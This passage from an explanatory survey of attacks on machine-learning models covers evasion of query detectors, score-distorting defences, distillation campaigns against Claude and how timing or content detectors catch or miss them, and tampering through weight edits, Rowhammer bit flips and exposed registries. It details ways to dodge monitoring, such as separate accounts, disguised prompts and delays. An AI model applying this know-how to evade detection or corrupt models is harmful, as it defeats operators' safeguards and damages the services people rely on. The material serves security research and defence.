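The probe changes every value by 3, but the rounding removes these changes, so all three of its fingerprints match the original's. The unrelated picture shares no fingerprints with either.

A third detector, PIHA, uses a perceptual hash, which is designed to give similar-looking images similar codes. Another approach checks for accounts whose images often get nearly equal scores for the two most likely labels, since such images lie close to the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues object that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably already close to success.

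### How attackers evade similarity checks

In 2023, an attack called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS) defeated several similarity detectors. OARS is an adaptive attack, meaning it was designed with the defence in mind. It adds random changes to an existing attack's queries so that the detector no longer flags them as similar. To do this, it has to probe the detector as well as the model. A service that rejects suspicious queries or closes accounts makes this possible, because the attacker learns something from each reaction about how similar queries can be before the detector flags them.

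The defender could flag images that match less closely, but harmless images would then match more often too. A security camera, for example, may submit thousands of frames of the same empty corridor.

Lee and colleagues found a second weakness, which requires less probing. Detectors compare images using a shortcut, because full comparisons would take too long, and the shortcut can be wrong. In the 12-value example, lowering the first value of the original from 52 to 49 would make it round to 0 instead of 50. The whole first block would get a new code, although nobody could see the difference. Lee and colleagues used this kind of mismatch to evade Blacklight while running the Boundary Attack, and still produced adversarial images with small changes.

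Their analysis also shows why checking only some of the fingerprints is risky. If an image has $N$ blocks, the detector checks $r$ of them, and $\alpha$ blocks still match an earlier image, the chance of missing every match is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With 1,000 blocks and 100 checks, the detector misses a query with 50 matching blocks only 0.5% of the time. If the attacker reduces the number of matching blocks to 5, the detector misses the query 59% of the time. The formula holds if the detector checks the same blocks in both images. But under the paper's definition, the detector draws a separate random sample from each image, so a match counts only if both samples include it. The detector would then miss even the query with 50 matching blocks about 60% of the time.

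### Watching the scores as well

Lee and colleagues' own detector works in two phases. The first looks for groups of similar images, using secret random choices so that attackers can't predict which images will match. It can use a looser standard of similarity than other detectors do, because the second phase filters out false alarms by examining how the model's scores change from one query to the next.

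Suppose five frames from a security camera get scores of 0.93, 0.90, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.93 for "cat". Five queries from an attack might get 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.82. The attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the scores follow a trend, while the camera's scores fluctuate. The defender can look for this trend even if the service returns only labels, since the model still calculates the scores internally.

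In experiments, the detector caught every attack sequence from four attacks, including HopSkipJump and Square Attack, with false alarms on at most 6% of sequences. Existing detectors caught 97%, with false alarms on up to 42%. The detector also caught OARS and an attack that works on an image's spatial frequencies, which other researchers had used to evade Blacklight.

Both of those attacks were designed to defeat similarity checks, so they are a weaker test of the second phase. An attacker who knew about that phase might try to disguise the trend in the scores, for instance by mixing in unrelated queries. The assumption about harmless images is questionable too. If a cat walks slowly out of the camera's view, its score will probably fall gradually, much as it would in an attack.

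### Distorting the scores

A service can also return misleading scores without interfering with the queries. Score-based attacks try to lower the margin, the difference between the two highest scores, until it reaches zero and the label changes. A defence can report a false margin without changing the label, but this also gives honest users less reliable scores.

The best-known defence of this kind is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022. Its first version divided the range of possible margins into intervals and reversed the direction of change within each one, so that an image moving closer to misclassification appeared to move further from it. An attacker who realised this could look for changes that appeared to move the image further from misclassification. A second version therefore alternated between true and reversed directions.

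Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, showed that the second version of AAA did not protect well enough against an attacker who searches in one direction until progress stops, then reverses. A model with this defense classified 61.7% of images correctly under ordinary attack, but only 41.5% under the reversing attack.

Their replacement, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), breaks the margin into many small pieces and shifts alternate pieces up or down. If $L$ is the true margin, $\tau$ the width of an interval, $b$ the lower end of the interval that contains $L$, and $h$ a number between 0 and 1, the false margin is one of

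$$L_{high} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(L - b) \qquad L_{low} = b + h\tau - h(L - b)$$

The position of $L$ within the interval determines which formula applies. A smaller true margin gives a smaller false margin on the upper pieces and a larger false margin on the lower pieces.

With $\tau = 8$, $h = 0.3$ and each interval cut into ten pieces that alternate between the two formulas, an attack that is making steady progress looks like this:

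| True margin | Formula | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 11.6 | Low | 9.32 |
| 10.8 | High | 12.36 |
| 10.0 | Low | 9.80 |
| 9.2 | High | 11.24 |
| 8.4 | Low | 10.28 |

An attacker at 11.6 who accepts only smaller margins would reject all four better images. One who accepts only larger margins would move to 10.8 and then get stuck, because every later margin is below 12.36.

Fu and colleagues report that DLD kept accuracy high on ImageNet even under their worst-case adaptive attacks. DLD needs no access to the model's internals and takes almost no compute to run. The distortion never exceeds $\tau$, but a wide interval could still mislead a customer who uses the score to decide, for example, which images to send to a human reviewer.

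*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that calculates the false scores it returns. For each query, the defence works out which changes to the image would actually lower the margin, then adjusts the scores so that the attacker's estimate points as far from those changes as possible. It keeps the top label and limits the total change to the scores.

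For example, suppose the true margin rises by 2 for each unit of brightness in one pixel and by 1 for each unit in another, but the false scores imply slopes of −1 and −0.5. An attacker who moves against the false slopes with a step of 0.1 brightens the pixels by 0.1 and 0.05. The true margin then rises by 0.25 instead of falling.

Many earlier defences added random noise to the scores, which attackers can average out by repeating queries, as Lowd and Meek predicted for spam filters. This defence always gives the same answer to the same query, so repeating queries doesn't help the attacker. Unlike DLD, it requires the model's internal derivatives, so only someone with full access to the model can use it.

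Javeri and colleagues claim to prove that the defence slows attacks that estimate slopes. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how far the attacker can be from finishing after a given number of steps, and shows that the defence raises this limit. That weakens the attacker's guarantee of success but doesn't prove that the attack will take longer. The experiments, which cover three types of network and four attacks, are better evidence. Javeri and colleagues say the defence also held up against adaptive attacks.

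The table compares how these defences did against attackers who knew about them.

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity detectors such as Blacklight | OARS; the attack by Lee and colleagues | Attackers evaded detection |
| Similarity plus score changes | OARS; the frequency attack | Detector still caught them |
| AAA, second version | The reversing attack by Fu and colleagues | Accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% |
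| DLD | Its designers' adaptive attacks | Accuracy stayed high |
| Gradient confusion | Its designers' adaptive attacks | Defence remained effective |

The designers of the last two defences and of the detector that watches score changes ran the tests themselves. AAA also looked strong until other researchers attacked it. Distorting the scores has no effect on label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and the best label-only attacks now need very few queries to fool an ordinary model.

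### Extraction campaigns against language models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying capabilities from its Claude models. It said the three had together generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Their alleged aim was to train their own models on Claude's responses, which is called distillation, rather than to find inputs that Claude would get wrong.

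| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the queries allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for use in training, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

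That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might make. According to Anthropic, the companies gained access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that it closed. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic says the overall pattern of requests revealed the campaigns. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a request is unremarkable on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Accounts linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training data for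 a reasoning model.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests whoever ran the campaign was watching the results closely, though an ordinary reseller's customers might also switch to a new model quickly.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, and in some cases from what industry partners had seen. It described this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies and used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) presents the story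 as an accusation by Anthropic and notes that OpenAI had made a similar one against DeepSeek the year before.

In the same month, Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts in a report on threats, including attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites this report and two later ones from Anthropic. The first, from September, described a relay that used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass on nearly 300,000 requests from customers, and a separate campaign that switched between 273 accounts. In the second, from 12 October, Anthropic said its classifiers had banned tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of an account starting a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

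In an advisory dated 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, published in October 2026, reports that Anthropic had by then attributed campaigns to seven laboratories based in China, and that none of these disclosures show how much Chinese AI development depends on distillation. Counting the exchanges in a campaign doesn't measure how much the asker's own model learned from the answers.

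### Comparing traffic with normal traffic

Researchers have tried to detect extraction from the prompts. PRADA (2019) looks for accounts whose queries have an unusual distribution. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies a similar idea to any batch of queries, whether from one account or many.

Their detector first uses a language model to turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of 1,500 queries with past queries from ordinary users, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

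$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

Here $X$ is the ordinary batch and $Y$ the new one. The first $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of ordinary queries, the second between pairs of new queries, and the third between an ordinary query and a new one. Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.2 to each other. If the new batch is also ordinary, the result is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. If the new queries instead have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.15 to ordinary ones, the result is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.5.

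The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than 95% of the results from comparisons between ordinary batches, so it needs no examples of attacks.

Mixing attack queries with ordinary ones quickly weakens the signal. If a share $\rho$ of the batch comes from the attacker, the expected $\text{MMD}^2$ is $\rho^2$ times its value for a batch of only attack queries. When the share is 5%, the 0.5 in the example falls to 0.00125. Because the detector averages over many pairs of queries, it can still detect differences this small, but not reliably.

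The table shows how often each of four detectors raised an alarm, as a percentage averaged over 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual each query is on its own, and SEAT is another detector designed for individual accounts.

| Detector | No attack queries (false alarms) | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
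| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

PRADA was built to monitor one account at a time. Liu and colleagues adapted it and the other older detectors to work on batches of text, so its low figures don't measure how well it does its original job.

MMD's false-alarm rate is 0.3%, lower than the 5% expected from the threshold. This is probably because the detector compares each new batch with 20 ordinary batches and averages the results, and these averages vary less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

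The tests may also have made detection easier than it would be in practice. Normal queries in each pairing came from a narrow source, such as film reviews or medical questions, and the detector learned what was normal from the same source. A real service has customers with very different needs that change over time. A hospital that starts sending thousands of similar medical questions could look much like an attacker.

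Several months later, some of the same researchers published a broader comparison, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They tested six extraction attacks and ten defences, including MMD, SEAT and PRADA. MMD and SEAT recognised QEDKS, an attack that generates its queries from templates and follow-up questions. But neither could reliably distinguish ordinary traffic from SeqKD, which takes questions from a fixed collection of user requests and public test sets and trains a surrogate on the answers.

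An attacker doesn't seem to lose much by choosing the attack that is harder to detect. With 1,000 queries each, SeqKD's surrogate averaged 61.1% on six standard tests and QEDKS's averaged 59.1%. The two surrogates' responses were also about equally similar to the target's. These scores don't show how much either surrogate learned from the target, because both started from a model already trained to follow instructions.

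The other defences in the comparison had similar gaps. One method of altering responses to make them less useful for training worked against QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD. Watermarks in the responses often left no detectable trace in the surrogate, even when the attacker hadn't tried to remove them.

### When attackers are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if there are few attackers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and one in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. A detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would flag 99 attackers and 9,999 honest accounts.

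| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 99 |
| Honest users | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged accounts belong to attackers. If the service closed every flagged account, it would lose 101 honest customers for each attacker it stopped.

Improving the detection rate to 100% would catch only one more attacker. Reducing false alarms would help much more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 9% of flagged accounts would belong to attackers. For half of them to belong to attackers, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, roughly the share of attackers among all accounts.

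The 6% rate that Lee and colleagues report for their image detector would be far too high for automatic bans in these conditions. If one sequence of queries in 10,000 came from an attack, only about one alarm in 600 would be correct. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% is harder to judge without knowing what share of its accounts belongs to distillers. If it means fewer than one honest account in 1,000 gets banned, many customers could still be wrongly banned.

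A second, independent detector can help. If the service in the example ran one with the same error rates on the 10,098 flagged accounts, the second detector would flag 98 attackers and about 100 honest users. Almost half of the accounts flagged twice would then belong to attackers. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. For example, a company that sends thousands of similar prompts for a legitimate reason might set off any detector that examines prompts.

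### Finding the other accounts in a campaign

Khilar's second test uses only the times at which requests arrive and responses finish, not the content of the prompts. In an earlier study, Khilar found that a content-based detector identified only 12% to 31% of the accounts in a campaign, although 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged did belong to the campaign. The second test starts from accounts flagged this way and looks for others that the same software controls.

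A program that collects responses usually sends a request and waits for the answer before sending the next. If eight copies of the program share 40 accounts, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one goes quiet, another soon becomes active. Forty unrelated customers would sometimes all be busy at once and sometimes all be idle.

Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the number of requests in progress across the whole group by the sum of the variances for each account. Unrelated accounts give a ratio of about 1. If each worker picks an account at random and is busy for a fraction $p$ of the time, $M$ accounts give

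$$R = \frac{1 - p}{1 - p/M}$$

With workers busy 80% of the time and 40 accounts, $R$ is 0.2 / 0.98, or about 0.2. Other ways of sharing accounts produce other patterns. For instance, if the workers go through a list of accounts in order, neighboring accounts tend to be busy at overlapping times.

In the main tests, the method started with 20% of a campaign's accounts and ranked all the others on the service. For several common ways of sharing accounts, it ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time after 20 minutes. Unrelated accounts are so much more numerous, however, that many can still appear near the top of the list. In one test, the method ranked an account from a randomly shared pool above an unrelated one 97% of the time after the full run, but only 72% of the accounts at the top of its list belonged to the pool. For a pool that always used the least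 busy account, that share was 29%.

Khilar also ran the method on three hours of records from Chutes, a public service for running AI models. The records contained no known extraction campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones. The method worked about as well as before when it started from known accounts, but when it searched the whole service without a starting point, it failed to find the simulated campaign in any of the three hours.

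The search found real groups of accounts that appeared to share software. One had 46 accounts, each of which completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. The counts would have varied much more if the requests had been divided among the accounts at random. Khilar found a second group, of 56 accounts, only after repeating the search on the busiest accounts. Either group might be legitimate, since a company can have ordinary reasons to spread its work over several accounts. In the tests, a simulated company that did this was the easiest pool to find.

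If a service has ten honest groups like this for every campaign, only 9% of the groups found by timing alone will be campaigns. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to expand an investigation that already has evidence of extraction, and advises against using it for automatic bans.

Attackers who know about the method can escape it by giving each worker its own account. No analysis of timing can then distinguish their records from those of unrelated customers running one program each. In the simulations, using separate accounts barely hindered the attacker when each account could send plenty of requests. When accounts had tight limits and the attacker could run only a few workers, separate accounts reduced the number of requests to between 55% and 61% of what sharing would have allowed. When workers shared a list, random delays of two seconds were enough to spoil the search from known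 accounts, but the shared list remained detectable even with delays of 30 seconds.

Avoiding both kinds of detection takes more accounts. Khilar assumes that a content detector becomes more certain as an account sends more queries, with a signal that grows as $\epsilon\sqrt{v}$ after $v$ queries. To keep every account below an alarm threshold $z$, a campaign of $n$ queries needs at least

$$M = \frac{n\,\epsilon^2}{z^2}$$

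accounts. With 100,000 queries, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $z = 4$, that is 63 accounts, and the attacker needs 63 workers running at once to give each account its own. For a developer with a proxy network of 20,000 accounts, this is hardly an obstacle.

Disguising the prompts may reduce how much the attacker gains from them. Khilar's earlier study trained a small model on 3,000 responses and measured how much it improved at school mathematics problems. When the prompts were problems copied from a public data set, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points, but the content detector caught every such campaign. When a language model had rewritten the problems to sound like ordinary users' prompts, the detector caught almost none of the campaigns, and the score rose by 4.4 points.

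## Using what was learned to change the model itself

The attacks described so far leave the target model unchanged. An attacker with write access can instead alter the model so that it makes the error they want, even on an undisguised input. Someone who can write to a model can usually read it too, and can learn more from the weights than from any number of queries. Probing is therefore most useful to an attacker who can write to the model but not read it, or who wants to make the smallest change that works.

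### Four places to tamper

| What the attacker changes | Example | What earlier probing adds |
|---|---|---|
| The decision code around the model | Raise the threshold for blocking a message | Almost nothing, except how far to raise it |
| The model file | Edit one weight or replace the whole file | Little if the attacker can read the file, but a surrogate to put in its place if they can't |
| The weights in memory | Flip a few bits while the model is running | Knowledge of the model's behaviour, but not of where each weight is |
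| The software that runs the model | Alter every input just before the model processes it | A way to test the alteration in advance |

An attacker who can edit a filter's decision code can get one message through by raising the threshold. The attacker needs to learn only that the filter blocks the message. If the filter reports scores, the attacker can also learn from a single query how far to raise the threshold.

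An attacker who can replace the model file but not read it could train a surrogate on the model's outputs, edit the surrogate and install it instead. The surrogate would need to match the original closely, since users might notice if ordinary inputs got different labels. Tramèr and colleagues made copies that close, but only of small models.

Changing the software that runs the model can take even less knowledge. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) describes hypothetical malware in a self-driving car that adds a fixed pattern to every camera image before the model processes it. The pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation, which makes a classifier mislabel almost any image that contains it. These patterns transfer between models, so the attacker needs to know only that the model classifies images. However,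 the malware needs extensive privileges, and an attacker who has those could make the software return the wrong label directly.

### Changing a threshold or a weight

The six-word filter the spammer probed earlier blocks messages whose word weights total more than 3, and "free winner click" totals 6. A spammer with write access could get this message through by raising the threshold to 6, or by changing the weight of "meeting" from −2 to −3 and adding that word to the message. The last column shows how many of the 64 possible combinations of the six words the filter blocks.

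| Change | "free winner click" | "free winner click meeting" | Combinations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, blocked | 4, blocked | 12 |
| Threshold raised from 3 to 6 | 6, passed | 4, passed | 0 |
| "meeting" lowered from −2 to −3 | 6, blocked | 3, passed | 10 |

No combination of these words can total more than 6, so the filter blocks nothing at the new threshold. In a filter with a larger vocabulary, the same threshold would let through all spam with totals up to 6. Users would soon complain, and the owner could confirm the problem by sending almost any message that the filter used to block.

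The new weight affects only messages that contain "meeting". Legitimate messages with that word now score lower, but they already passed. The label changes for only two combinations, "free winner click meeting" and the same message with "table" added. An owner who tested the filter on a sample of old spam would notice the change only if the sample included one of these.

The spammer needs to know more to make this subtler change, because they have to choose a word that is rare in other spam and work out how far to lower its weight. The earlier probing identified "meeting" as a good word but didn't reveal its weight, so a spammer who couldn't read the model would have to guess. Lowering the weight too far does no extra harm in this filter, but in a larger one it could let through other spam that contains the word.

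### Editing a spam filter on its server

*Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker with access to the cloud server where a customer trains and runs a model. This could be a dishonest employee or an intruder. The attacker knows the training data, the features and every weight, so they would learn nothing from probing the model.

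The attacker wants the filter to accept certain spam emails without getting noticeably worse at its job. Starting from the trained weights $W_{old}$, they look for new weights $W_{new}$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{x \in D} \log p(x) + \alpha\,\|W_{old} - W_{new}\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of chosen emails and $p(x)$ is the probability the edited model assigns to the attacker's desired label for email $x$. The first term rewards the wrong answers, and the second penalises large changes to the weights. The attacker adjusts the weights in small steps until every chosen email passes. After every 10,000 steps without success, they reduce $\alpha$ by 10% to allow larger changes.

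When the attacker chooses a single email, this method changes the weight of every word in it by the same amount. In the six-word filter, it would get "free winner click" through by lowering all three words' weights by 1. The squared changes add up to 3, compared with 9 if the attacker lowered "free" alone by 3. But with all three weights lowered, no combination of words would total more than 3, so the filter would block nothing. A small change to the weights can therefore have a large effect on the filter's behaviour, although a real email contains more words, so each weight would need to move less.

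Liao and colleagues tested the method on a logistic-regression spam filter trained on the Enron emails. Changing the filter to let one chosen spam email through lowered its accuracy by only 0.68 percentage points on average, but letting five through lowered it by nearly 45 points. About half the emails in the data were spam, so the filter was then little better than chance. Changes to a neural network that recognised handwritten digits were harder to notice, because they lowered its accuracy by 0.35 points for one chosen image and 0.39 for two.

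They also tried poisoning the training data instead of editing the weights, by adding the chosen spam emails, labelled "legitimate", before training. This worked in 5% of trials with one email and never with two or more. A few mislabelled examples among thousands of correct ones had hardly any influence, whereas an attacker editing the weights could keep going until the emails passed.

### Flipping bits with known weights

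While a model is running, its weights are stored in the computer's memory as bits. Flipping a bit changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. An attacker who can flip bits but can't freely rewrite the memory has to choose carefully which bits to flip.

The attacks below mostly target models with 8-bit weights, which are whole numbers from −128 to 127 that the software multiplies by a scaling factor. The first bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 00010110 is 16 + 4 + 2 = 22. Flipping the first bit, called the sign bit, changes a weight more than any other single flip. In this example, it gives 10010110, or −106.

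In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) assumed that the attacker knows all the model's weights and has a small batch of test data. They considered this realistic because many services use public models, and because private weights can leak through side channels. A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveals something about the data.

DeepHammer chooses which bits to flip, one at a time. It calculates how strongly each bit affects the model's error, tries flipping the most influential ones on the attacker's copy, and ranks them by how much accuracy the copy loses. It then selects the most damaging flip that the target computer's memory allows, and repeats this until the model is no better than random guessing.

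This took between 2 and 24 flips across 12 combinations of model and data set. Two flips reduced the ImageNet accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, from 72% to 0.2%. The damage depended almost entirely on which bits were flipped. In ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, 21 chosen flips reduced accuracy to chance, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point.

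Yao and colleagues could also partly control the resulting errors. When they chose the flips using only images from one class, ResNet-20 assigned 99.6% of all test images to that class after 18 flips, an error that would be easy to notice.

### Flipping bits with incomplete knowledge

*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows everything. Its attack, B3FA, starts with no knowledge of the model's design or weights and uses no training or test data. But the attacker knows or guesses the format in which the computer stores the weights, and can run an ordinary program on the same machine.

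The attacker learns the model's design from the timing of its operations, which affects a cache that the attacker's program shares with the model's. A second side channel reveals some of the bits in the weights. Ghavami and colleagues call this share the recovery rate and tested rates from 50% to 100%. Higher rates take disproportionately longer to reach, with 90% taking about twice as long as 70%.

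B3FA is "semi-black-box" because the attacker's knowledge is incomplete. But the attacker doesn't probe the model, so B3FA isn't an exploratory attack in the sense used for the earlier cases.

The attacker estimates the missing bits by assuming that each weight is close to zero, as most weights in a trained network are. If the sign bit is 0, the weight is positive or zero, and the attacker fills the gaps with zeros to bring it as close to zero as possible. If the sign bit is 1, the weight is negative, and filling the gaps with ones does the same. If the sign bit is missing, the attacker tries both values and keeps the result closer to zero.

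| Recovered bits | Filled in as positive | Filled in as negative | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0?01?110 | 00010110 = 22 | Not possible | 22 |
| 11?01?01 | Not possible | 11101101 = −19 | −19 |
| ??100?01 | 00100001 = 33 | 11100101 = −27 | −27 |

The attacker then looks for important weights. In an image classifier, each convolutional layer consists of small groups of weights called filters. B3FA scores a filter $F$ with $n$ weights as

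$$I(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{w \in F} w^2}$$

B3FA takes the filter with the highest score, finds the weight furthest from zero and flips its sign bit. A weight of 112, for example, becomes −16, which is much closer to zero. B3FA then recalculates the filter's score and looks for the next weight to flip. This search requires no data, unlike DeepHammer's method, which has to measure the model's errors.

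The following results are for CIFAR-100, where random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Model | Recovery rate | Bit flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 80% | 20 | 69.84% | 8.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 20 | 69.84% | About 50% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 100 | 69.84% | About 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 20 | 75.96% | About 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 60% | 100 | 75.96% | About 40% |

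Ghavami and colleagues think the attack harms smaller networks more because they have fewer wrongly estimated bits at a given recovery rate. Another reason may be that the scoring formula makes the attack tend to select filters with few weights, where each weight probably matters more. If every weight is 50, a filter with nine weights scores 16.7 and one with 900 scores only 1.7. MobileNetV2 has many filters with only nine weights.

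The B3FA paper compares its attack with the older gradient-based attack that DeepHammer built on. On ResNet-50, with 90% of the bits recovered, the older attack lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, even after 100 flips. But the paper filled in the missing bits at random for the older attack and used its own estimates for B3FA. Random guesses would get about 5% of all sign bits wrong, and each such mistake moves a weight by 128, so the older attack worked from a badly distorted copy of the model. The comparison doesn't show whether B3FA did better because of how it chooses bits or because its estimates were better.

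B3FA also solves an easier problem than a discreet attacker faces. It is designed to ruin the model, which many different sets of bit flips will do. An attacker who wants to cause one chosen error and leave other answers alone also has to know how a change would affect those other answers.

### Could a surrogate show which bits to flip?

Yao and colleagues suggested another way to attack a model without knowing its weights, but left it for future work. An attacker would query the target, train a surrogate on the labels it returns, find the most damaging bit flips in the surrogate, and make the same flips in the target.

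Models that behave alike can have different weights in the same positions, which makes it hard to use a surrogate to choose which of the target's weights to change. Suppose the target's output is $3h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ responds to fur and $h_2$ to whiskers. A surrogate could learn the two features in the opposite order and calculate $h_1 + 3h_2$. The two models would give identical answers, but the first weight would matter more in the target than in the surrogate. An attack image can transfer because both models receive the same pixels, but a list of weight positions may not, because the same position can have a different role in each model.

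The plan is more plausible if the owner started from a public model and trained it further on their own data, as Yao and colleagues note many owners do. An attacker who started from the same public model might get a surrogate whose individual weights still roughly matched the target's. Much of the useful knowledge would then come from the public model rather than from the queries. Neither DeepHammer nor B3FA tests how well bit flips chosen on a query-trained surrogate would transfer to the target.

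### Memory faults outside the laboratory

Both attacks use Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets one program flip bits in another program's data. Ghavami and colleagues write that it can flip any bit at any address. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) tested real memory in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* and found the attack much more restricted. Only about 0.036% of the memory cells in their main test could flip, and the positions of those cells differed from chip to chip.

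Memory is divided into pages, each holding 4,096 8-bit weights. To flip a chosen bit, the attacker needs a page of physical memory with a weak cell in the same position. In the 128 megabytes that Tol and colleagues examined, an attacker could almost certainly find a page that could flip any one chosen bit. The chance of finding a page that could flip two chosen bits was 3%, and for three it was 0.003%.

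These limits ruined earlier plans for planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain pattern. One published method called for 44 flips in ResNet-20, but only one was possible in the memory. With that single flip, the model gave the chosen label to 5% of images containing the pattern, down from 95% with all 44.

Tol and colleagues then designed an attack that flips at most one bit per page. After ten flips on real hardware, the model gave the chosen label to 93% of images with the pattern, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92% to 89%. The attacker must know all the weights and have some test data. Larger models also needed many more flips, including 1,475 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

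DeepHammer also flips at most one bit per page, but B3FA has no such limit and can choose several weights from one small filter, which would often be on the same page. Ghavami and colleagues ran their experiments on ten memory modules but don't report how many of the chosen bits each module could flip. The number of weak cells in the memory matters too. When Yao and colleagues limited DeepHammer to one in a thousand of the weak cells they had found, two of four models no longer fell to chance accuracy.

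All these experiments used ordinary computer memory, but large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU and reduced models' accuracy by up to 80%. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, GPUHammer cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit.

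One flip can do this if the weights are floating-point numbers, which store an exponent separately. Flipping the first exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. The attacker can therefore choose which bit to flip much more easily than with 8-bit weights, and needs less detailed knowledge of the model.

Attacks published in 2026 can do more than damage a model. heise online's *GPUBreach* describes one that lets a program read and write any part of the GPU's memory and then take full control of the computer. Tom's Hardware reports that two others, GeForge and GDDRHammer, can do the same. An attacker with this access can read the weights and rewrite as many as they like, so they would not need to estimate missing bits or probe the model to learn about it.

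*GPUThor* (2026) says that turning on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair flipped ones, was enough to stop the four earlier GPU attacks, but it describes a new one aimed at GPUs with error correction. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about GDDRHammer and GeForge, says those two attacks don't currently affect the A100 and H100, two NVIDIA GPUs common in data centres. The error correction built into those GPUs' memory chips probably hides single flips, but future attacks that flip several bits at once might get around it.

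### Models that outsiders can overwrite

An attacker can also change a model without a memory fault if its owner has left the file where anyone can change it. Companies often package software, including models, as container images and store them online in a registry. A server downloads the image from the registry when it starts a new copy of the software.

In *Exposed Container Registries* (2023), de Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro reported finding a substantial number of registries that anyone could read without logging in. They downloaded more than 20,000 images, over nine terabytes in total. Trend Micro's later *Silent Sabotage* surveyed 3,579 registries and counted 480 AI-related images, compared with none in 2023. These contained 1,453 different models, almost half in ONNX, an open file format.

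An attacker who can download a model gets every weight without querying it and can plan an evasion attack or a subtle edit on their own computer. To tamper with the deployed model, they would also need permission to upload a changed model image, and the owner's servers would have to download it.

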